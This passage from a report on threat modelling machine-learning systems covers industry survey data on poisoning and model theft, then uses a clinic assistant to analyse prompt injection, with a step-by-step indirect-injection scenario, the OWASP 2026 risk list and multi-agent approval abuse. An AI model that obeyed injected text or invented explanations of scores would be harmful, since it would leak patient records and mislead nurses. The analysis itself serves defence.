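In their questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues distinguished access within a company from access by third parties, and counted clients as part of the company. In the clinic example, the clinics are clients, so the engineers could truthfully answer that no third party can reach the training data or send queries, although every clinic can do both. The figures are therefore a guide to attacks by the general public, but they may leave out many systems that a dishonest customer could attack.

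The poisoning figure has another weakness. Of the participants whose training data were closed to outsiders, about 42% took at least some of the data from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from them. An attacker who can't access the company's dataset may still be able to edit a web page it came from. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, which exposes their systems to the backdoor risk at flow 4 in the clinic diagram.

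Grosse and colleagues argue that researchers assume attackers can do more than they really can. In one collection of 16 poisoning papers, 13 studied attacks that altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three studied attacks that altered more. In practice, the share of data from public sources tended to be either zero or large, and was rarely between 10% and 30%. Souly and colleagues' later result for language models weakens this argument, because they found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

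The same argument applies to queries, except for simple models. About 36% of participants allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, 13% set a higher limit and 16% set no limit. Of 40 papers on model stealing, 35 needed at least 100 queries, so a strict limit would stop most of the published attacks. It wouldn't necessarily stop the theft of the clinic's logistic regression, which takes only 41 queries. Small models may be common, since 53% of participants reported between 10 and 1,000 input features. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between input size and the number of queries allowed, which suggests that teams with easily copied models weren't setting tighter limits.

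Grosse and colleagues also found no significant link between participants' knowledge of AI security and any of the access settings. They tested 56 such relationships and corrected for the number of tests, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the people who know about an attack may not be the ones who decide who gets access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or the application may matter more.

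The survey relied on self-reporting, so participants could describe only the routes they knew about, and real exposure may be higher. More than three quarters of their companies had headquarters in North America or Europe. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to separate 4% from 35% but too large to rank extraction above evasion.

### A small survey of concerns

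In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning about their worries rather than about access. They recruited the participants at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. In a separate study, 15 students tried two hacking exercises.

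Kakkad and colleagues asked only the professionals about STRIDE, so industry and academia can't be compared on its categories. The professionals were most concerned about information disclosure and tampering, then spoofing and repudiation, and least concerned about denial of service and elevation of privilege. The paper gives no figures for this ranking, and with 12 people the ranking would mean little even with them. It happens to match the clinic example, where tampering and information disclosure lead to all five attacks.

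Eight of the professionals had worked with neural networks and chose the attack that best described the danger to them. Five picked poisoning, two picked altered inputs and one picked reverse engineering of the model. Ranking the attacks by how easily outsiders can get the access they need would give almost the reverse order, since few outsiders can reach training data and many can send queries. The sample is far too small to show that professionals in general worry about the wrong attack, but a team could ask itself the same question before a threat-modelling session.

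The data published by Kakkad and colleagues don't support their main finding, that professionals with a background in security are more concerned about attacks on machine learning. For security education, they report a probability of 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05. That is the probability of exactly the answers they received, but the test they used requires adding the probabilities of all results at least as unlikely, which gives about 0.07. The difference is also in the opposite direction, since one of the seven people with security education called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the five without it. For privacy education, they report 0.001, but their own formula gives 0.18.

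The students' exercises gave better evidence of skill. In the first, they trained a simple classifier by typing in sentences, and 12 of the 15 succeeded. In the second, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot by feeding it misleading messages until it misclassified a product. None succeeded within 15 minutes, although 10 specialised in information security. Only one student said such exercises had ever taught them about attacks on machine learning, while nine said they had learned about attacks on websites this way.

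Kakkad and colleagues summarise earlier interview studies with similar findings. In one study of small companies, practitioners often couldn't tell threats to machine learning from ordinary security threats. In another, with 21 participants, a main obstacle was a lack of exposure to the attacks and the tools for studying them.

None of these four studies measures how often machine-learning teams use Threat Dragon, pytm, ATLAS or any other threat-modelling tool. The surveys show what access exists and what a few people worry about, but not whether anyone started by drawing a diagram.

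### Deciding which attacks deserve effort

A designer can start with the access each attack requires, because an attack that needs something the attacker can't get is a low priority however much damage it would do. In the clinic example, black-box evasion, extraction and membership inference rank near the top because every clinic can send queries. Poisoning also ranks near the top because of flow 1. White-box evasion appears to be a low priority because no clinic has the model file.

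But attackers can acquire access. A clinic that extracts the logistic regression, for example, can then attempt white-box evasion. A stolen login or a breach of the registry has the same effect. Before dismissing an attack, the team should ask whether another attack on its list would supply the missing access. If so, the money is usually better spent on preventing that earlier attack. Rounding the probabilities makes extraction harder and so delays white-box evasion too, whereas adversarial training would help only against the evasion.

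Where attackers really do lack access, the easiest defence is to keep it that way. The team can record the assumption in the threat model, for example "only the training job can write to the registry", and name someone who will test it. Grosse and colleagues warn against basing a security assessment on settings that are easy to change. For example, a sales team could open the prediction service to the public in an afternoon, which would make the threat model out of date.

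Ratings based on judgement help teams decide what to discuss first, but they hide large differences. Suppose "medium" likelihood covers anything from one incident in two years to one in 20, and "medium" impact covers losses from €10,000 to €100,000. Two threats with the same pair of ratings could then differ a hundredfold in expected loss, from €500 to €50,000 a year. The pedestrian tests give more precise figures, such as a miss rate of 35.6% under FGSM, but these measure the damage once an attack is under way, not how often anyone will try one.

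A team can measure part of the risk on a test copy of its own system. In the clinic example, the team could send the 41 queries and see how closely the recovered weights match the real ones. It could add 50 doctored records to a copy of the training data, retrain the model and check whether patients with the odd billing codes now get lower scores. It could also run a membership inference attack on known members and non-members and record how many members the attack finds at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. These tests might take a few days, and the results can replace guesses about difficulty and damage. The team would still have to guess how often a clinic would try any of these attacks, and the threat model should label that estimate as a guess.

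## Language-model applications and agents

Suppose the company in the clinic example adds a language-model assistant to answer the clinics' messages. A clinic might ask whether its latest records arrived, what score a patient received, or whether someone can correct a wrong discharge date. To handle these requests, the assistant can search the training data, query the prediction service, change records and send replies. The assistant is an agent because it chooses its actions and carries them out through software tools.

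The assistant adds one process and six data flows to the diagram. It runs next to the prediction service, on the serving side of the boundary between training and serving.

| Flow | From | To | Carries | Trust boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Clinics | Assistant | Messages | Around the clinics |
| 10 | Assistant | Training data | Searches and corrections | Between training and serving |
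| 11 | Training data | Assistant | Records found | Between training and serving |
| 12 | Assistant | Prediction service | Queries | None |
| 13 | Prediction service | Assistant | Answers | None |
| 14 | Assistant | Clinics | Replies | Around the clinics |

In Threat Dragon, the new process brings six STRIDE prompts and the new flows bring 18, so the total rises from 54 to 78.

The assistant makes several of the five attacks easier. A clinic can ask "Do you hold a record for this person?" and the assistant will look, so the clinic no longer has to infer membership from prediction errors. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it protects the trained model and the assistant reads the records directly. A clinic can also ask the assistant to run the 41 queries that reveal the logistic regression. The prediction service's log will then show the assistant as the sender, so the service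 can't limit each clinic's queries unless the assistant reports which clinic made the request. An attacker could also poison the training data through flow 10, by changing records after they have passed the checks at ingestion.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when text that a language model reads changes its behaviour in a way the developer didn't intend. The text may come from an attacker or, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* points out, from a legitimate user. In one direct injection described in OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an attacker tells a customer-support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data and send emails. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in something the model reads while working for somebody else. OWASP's example is a web page with hidden instructions that make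 the model leak the conversation of a user who asked for a summary of the page.

The attack works because, before each step, the application joins the company's standing instructions, the clinic's message, any records found and the results of earlier tool calls into one sequence of tokens. The model continues the sequence, and if the continuation is a tool call, the application carries it out. The developer can label the parts and tell the model to follow only the company's instructions, but nothing enforces this.

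Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that developers use to protect databases from injected commands. In a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the value for the blank separately, so the database never runs the value as a command. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, says that in language models "instructions and data share one channel" and that every countermeasure therefore lowers the probability of an attack without reducing it to zero.

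An indirect injection in the clinic example could go like this:

1. Clinic B sends a patient record through flow 1. The free-text discharge note contains a sentence telling any assistant that reads it to copy the other records it has found into this one.
2. Ingestion stores the record with the rest of the training data.
3. Weeks later, clinic A asks the assistant about a patient whom both clinics have treated. The search returns both clinics' records through flow 11.
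4. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and sends a "correction" through flow 10 that copies clinic A's notes into clinic B's record.
5. Clinic B asks to see its own record and reads the notes.

The data flow diagram gives little warning of this. Its label for flow 11, "records found", is accurate, and the records arrive as they were stored. The prompt "tampering" beside that flow will probably lead the team only to make the connection more secure. The attacker's text crossed the boundary around the clinics at step 1, but the team probably reviewed that flow with the readmission model in mind, and that model is a logistic regression, which can't interpret the text of a discharge note. At step 4, the boundary that matters is between sentences in the text inside the assistant, and the diagram doesn't show it.

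It helps to label each flow into the assistant with who could have written the text it carries, which for flows 9 and 11 is any clinic. It also helps to split the assistant into two processes, the language model and the ordinary program that carries out its tool calls, with one flow in each direction between them. This raises the number of prompts from 78 to 90, but it gives the team somewhere to put a check that doesn't depend on the model. If the program lets a request from clinic A read and change only clinic A's records, the search at step 3 never returns the planted note, and even if it did, the correction at step 4 would fail.

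### ThreMoLIA and machine-drafted threat models

Labelling every flow this way takes time. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a tool that would use a language model to produce the first draft for applications that themselves contain language models. The researchers, who work at the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden with an unnamed industrial partner, hope to save time and need fewer security experts. It is a vision paper, written before much of the tool existed.

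The tool takes design documents, requirements, architecture diagrams and earlier threat models of the same or similar systems. After release, it also takes monitoring data, so that it can redraft the threat model when somebody adds a component. It has five steps:

1. It collects these documents in a database.
2. It picks out the documents most relevant to the user's request by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts are similar.
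3. It builds a prompt from fixed instructions for threat modelling, the user's request, a reasoning strategy and the documents it has picked.
4. The language model drafts the threats, guided by STRIDE, MITRE ATLAS or the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, and takes countermeasures from ATLAS.
5. The tool checks the draft and gives it a "health score". The user can then revise the request and try again.

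The last step checks the file format and then uses metamorphic relations, which test a program when nobody knows the right answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect and sees whether the output changes accordingly. In the clinic example, renaming the registry shouldn't change any threats, and removing the model hub should remove the threat of a backdoored pretrained model. Such tests can catch an unstable draft but not a threat that the model leaves out every time, because two drafts that both omit membership inference are consistent. Jedrzejewski and colleagues haven't chosen their relations yet because they first need measures of threat-model quality, and the field has no established ones.

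The early results consist of one trial. Jedrzejewski and colleagues described a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than those available now, and asked for a threat model without giving examples or using the database. The response mentioned ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 and left the researchers to choose which to follow and whether to cover the whole system or one component. It was unclear whether ChatGPT would use STRIDE or another method. The researchers found this encouraging enough to continue, but they report no count of correct, missing or invented threats.

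Other studies provide very little evidence on what machine-written drafts omit or invent. The evidence for Wäspi's extension of ThreatFinderAI, which also drafts threats with a language model, comes from interviews. Omissions are easier to count than inventions. If experts list 44 threats, as they did for Sharif's experiment, and a draft of 60 includes 33 of them, the draft has omitted 11, or a quarter. The other 27 might be inventions or threats the experts missed, so someone has to judge each one.

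An ordinary program can easily catch some errors. It can reject any threat that refers to an element not on the diagram, and it can require a written reason when an element has no threats. It won't catch a plausible but useless countermeasure, such as encryption against membership inference, so a person who understands the attack has to read the draft.

The choice of documents can introduce errors too. Jedrzejewski and colleagues warn that a model may miss important details when given too many documents, or may never receive the end of a text that exceeds its input limit. They also note that language models tend to be biased towards text written by other language models. Since the tool reuses earlier threat models, a mistake in one machine-written draft could spread to the next. They do not list prompt injection among the challenges for their tool, although it reads documents that many people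 can edit. Someone could try to hide a weakness by adding a sentence to a design document that tells the model not to report it.

### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of risks, short enough to check a draft against in one meeting. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition on 3 August 2026. Practitioners had always ranked the risks by vote, but for this edition the project also compared the vote with a record of problems that had occurred.

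In its announcement, OWASP gives the size of that record only as "thousands" of incidents. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, then used automatic classifiers to sort the 6,639 that contained enough detail. In the final ranking, the vote counts for three quarters and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override hundreds of practitioners.

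| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Example in the clinic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A discharge note gives the assistant orders |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The assistant shows clinic A a record from clinic B |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant only needs to correct dates but can change any field |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The downloaded language model isn't the one its page describes |
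| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | A clinic plants misleading messages in the assistant's fine-tuning data |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | One message sets off hundreds of searches |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents a reason for a low score and a nurse believes it |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | A clinic gets the assistant to list its tools and standing instructions |
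| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A search by similarity returns another clinic's records |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The clinic's browser runs code that the assistant wrote into a reply |

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten if ranked on incidents alone. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), misinformation had the widest gap on the list, ranking near the bottom in the practitioner vote and near the top by incidents. The two rankings were close for sensitive information disclosure, and both supported the rise of excessive agency.

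OWASP can't have used a weighted average of ranks, because a risk that came first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, behind any risk that came second or third in both. It presumably combined scores instead, in which case the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote also matters.

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to good defences, which keep clean exploits out of public databases. This may be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare, if most injections hit private systems whose owners never report them, or if a classifier filed injections that leaked records under "sensitive information disclosure". The choice of sources probably raises the count for misinformation, because a database of harm includes cases with no attacker, while a vulnerability database mostly lists flaws in particular products. Looking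 at both columns of evidence would help the clinic company, because a team that worries only about injection may forget to check whether the assistant's explanations of scores are true.

Identifiers from the OWASP list are easy to misread, so a threat model should give the year with the number. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for agents, LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. Jedrzejewski and colleagues used the 2023 numbers, so a tool that reuses old threat models could easily mix editions. pytm also has its own LLM04, which is training data poisoning, whereas OWASP's LLM04 is now supply chain.

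The list is written for language models, but it covers the five attacks on the readmission model to some extent.

| Attack | Closest entry in the 2026 list | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Named |
| Model theft | Unbounded consumption, which includes cloning a model through its answers | Named |
| Membership inference | Sensitive information disclosure, which includes leaks through the probabilities a model returns | Prompted |
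| Evasion | Prompt injection, which includes inputs that no human could read | Prompted |
| Model inversion | Sensitive information disclosure; vector and embedding weaknesses | Prompted |

These grades are provisional because they rest on published summaries of the entries. Model inversion comes close to "named" because the entry on vectors covers embedding inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a text from the vector that represents it. Model theft had its own entry in 2023, but a reader who scans only the current titles will miss it.

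The project's main advice is to assume that an attacker will fool the model and to build the rest of the system so that this does little harm. For the assistant, the program that carries out tool calls should have narrow permissions. If the store has records from twelve clinics of similar size and each request can reach only the requesting clinic's records, a successful injection exposes about a twelfth of the data. Telling the model to respect the clinics' privacy is unlikely to protect the records as well.

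OWASP limits this list to language models that are part of an application. In December 2025 it published a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for models that act through tools and keep a memory between sessions. The clinic assistant fits both descriptions, so the team should read both lists.

### Comparing frameworks on multi-agent threats

Agents create further problems when they work together. Suppose the company adds a second agent that books follow-up appointments, and the first agent can give it tasks. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) compared how well 16 security frameworks cover threats to such systems. They wrote the study for Crew Scaler, a small American organisation, in response to a request for information from NIST.

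One taxonomy of threats to multi-agent systems began with an 86-chapter description of such systems. A generative model went through the description part by part and suggested threats. The prompts required it to explain how each threat differed from the known risks of a single AI model. A professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI reviewed the roughly 1,700 candidates and revised or removed those that were redundant, wrongly described or out of scope. The final taxonomy has 193 main items in nine categories.

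This is a large example of machine-drafted threats, but it provides little evidence of how many the model invented. Nguyen and colleagues still refer to about 1,700 threats after the review, so most of the reduction to 193 items probably came from grouping similar threats, about nine to an item. In describing their method, they don't distinguish wrong threats from redundant ones.

Many of the threats concern the people who approve an agent's actions. An approval screen may show "Schedule follow-up emails" while the agents behind it query 50,000 customer records and call four other tools. If requests are approved automatically after a time limit, an attacker can submit one on Friday with a two-hour limit, and it will run before anyone returns on Monday. In the clinic example, a request labelled "Correct patient record" could hide a change to the label that marks a patient as readmitted. This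 would count as tampering under STRIDE, but a designer who relies on human approval might assume that approval already prevents it.

The researchers scored every framework against each item on a three-point scale, for 3,088 scores in total. The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative had the highest overall score, 65.3%, and also led in the design phase. The Generative AI Responsible AI Toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) led in development and operation. Five items were not covered by any framework.

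| Category with low coverage | Mean score across the 16 frameworks |
|---|---|
| Non-determinism | 1.231 |
| Data leakage | 1.340 |

Non-determinism means an agent may plan or act differently each time it receives the same task, which makes its safety hard to demonstrate. These two categories had the lowest averages. Nguyen and colleagues had set 2 as the minimum average they expected from an adequate framework.

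The top score of 65.3% is easy to misinterpret, because the researchers also conclude that no framework covers a majority of any single category. The means suggest a scale from 1 to 3, on which 65.3% is an average of 1.96 and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. At most 23% of the scores for non-determinism would then be above the minimum. If this reading is right, the best framework averages just below the scale's midpoint, and a designer shouldn't assume that it covers two thirds of the threats.

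The ranking depends heavily on judgement, because someone has to decide whether a general recommendation, such as "require approval for risky actions", covers a specific threat, such as a browser extension that presses the approval key. With items scored from 1 to 3 and weighted equally, raising eight of the top-ranked entry's 193 scores by one point would bring its average up to 2.

The choice of threats affects the scores even more. The prompts told the model to leave out risks that NIST had already documented, so NIST's guidelines could hardly score well on what remained. The taxonomy also lists tools that run invisibly behind inline suggestions twice, under visibility and under errors in choosing tools, and such overlap can give one idea extra weight. One of the ten parts of the knowledge base is about NVIDIA's NeMo software, and a knowledge base built around other products might have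 produced different threats. The study is a reasonable basis for considering OWASP's agent material when choosing a framework, but the decimal places in its scores are less trustworthy.

### STRIDE and probabilistic outputs

Some researchers also cite non-determinism when arguing against older threat-modelling methods. Nguyen and colleagues argue that most existing frameworks assume a fixed flow of control, clear trust boundaries, no memory between requests and recognisable hostile inputs, and that multi-agent systems satisfy none of these assumptions. Jedrzejewski and colleagues likewise write that non-deterministic components require new or adapted methods, although their tool would still use STRIDE among other frameworks. Defenders of STRIDE can reply that its categories describe the harm, so a data leak belongs in the same category whether or not it would happen again.

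The clinic assistant allows a simple test of this reply.

| What goes wrong | STRIDE category |
|---|---|
| The assistant believes a message that claims to come from the company's engineers | Spoofing |
| A planted note makes the assistant change another clinic's record | Tampering |
| The log shows that the assistant changed a record but not whose text led it to do so | Repudiation |
| The assistant copies clinic A's notes to where clinic B can read them | Information disclosure |
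| One message sets off hundreds of searches and uses up the day's budget | Denial of service |
| A clinic uses the assistant's permissions to read records it can't open itself | Elevation of privilege |
| The assistant invents a reason for a low score, and a nurse cancels the follow-up | None |

The reply holds for the first six rows. The last row has no category because it involves no attack. These methods are generally used to look for an outside attacker, whereas in October 2026 US agencies defined a separate class of incident in which the agent acts without instruction. Narrow permissions also limit the damage from such incidents.

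STRIDE can name the harm, but the label "Information disclosure" beside flow 14 doesn't lead an engineer to a discharge note that arrived weeks earlier through flow 1. For both the assistant and the logistic regression, STRIDE doesn't describe how a model can misuse or reveal what it reads. A list such as OWASP's can supply some of that knowledge. Probabilistic outputs don't explain the gap, because the logistic regression gives the same answer to the same query every time and STRIDE is just as vague about evasion there. Setting the language model to choose the most likely token at each step would make the assistant far more predictable, but the planted note could still work.

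Randomness matters much more when the team checks whether a countermeasure works. Suppose an injection has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding on each independent attempt. A team that tries it 20 times has about a 90% chance (0.995²⁰) of seeing no success, and may mark the threat as mitigated. The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 500 attempts is about 92% (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). The team would need 598 trials to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success, and would have to repeat them after every change to the model or its instructions.

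Practitioners disagree about the design implications. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize, whom ReversingLabs interviewed, argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent produces it afresh on every run. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth answers that permissions can be deterministic even when the model isn't. For the clinic assistant, Hayes's point is more useful at the design stage. The team can list the records each request can reach and confirm that list with a single run of an ordinary test, even though it can't list everything the model might write. Maccherone's advice applies to the remaining failures, such as a false explanation of a score, which permission checks can't stop.
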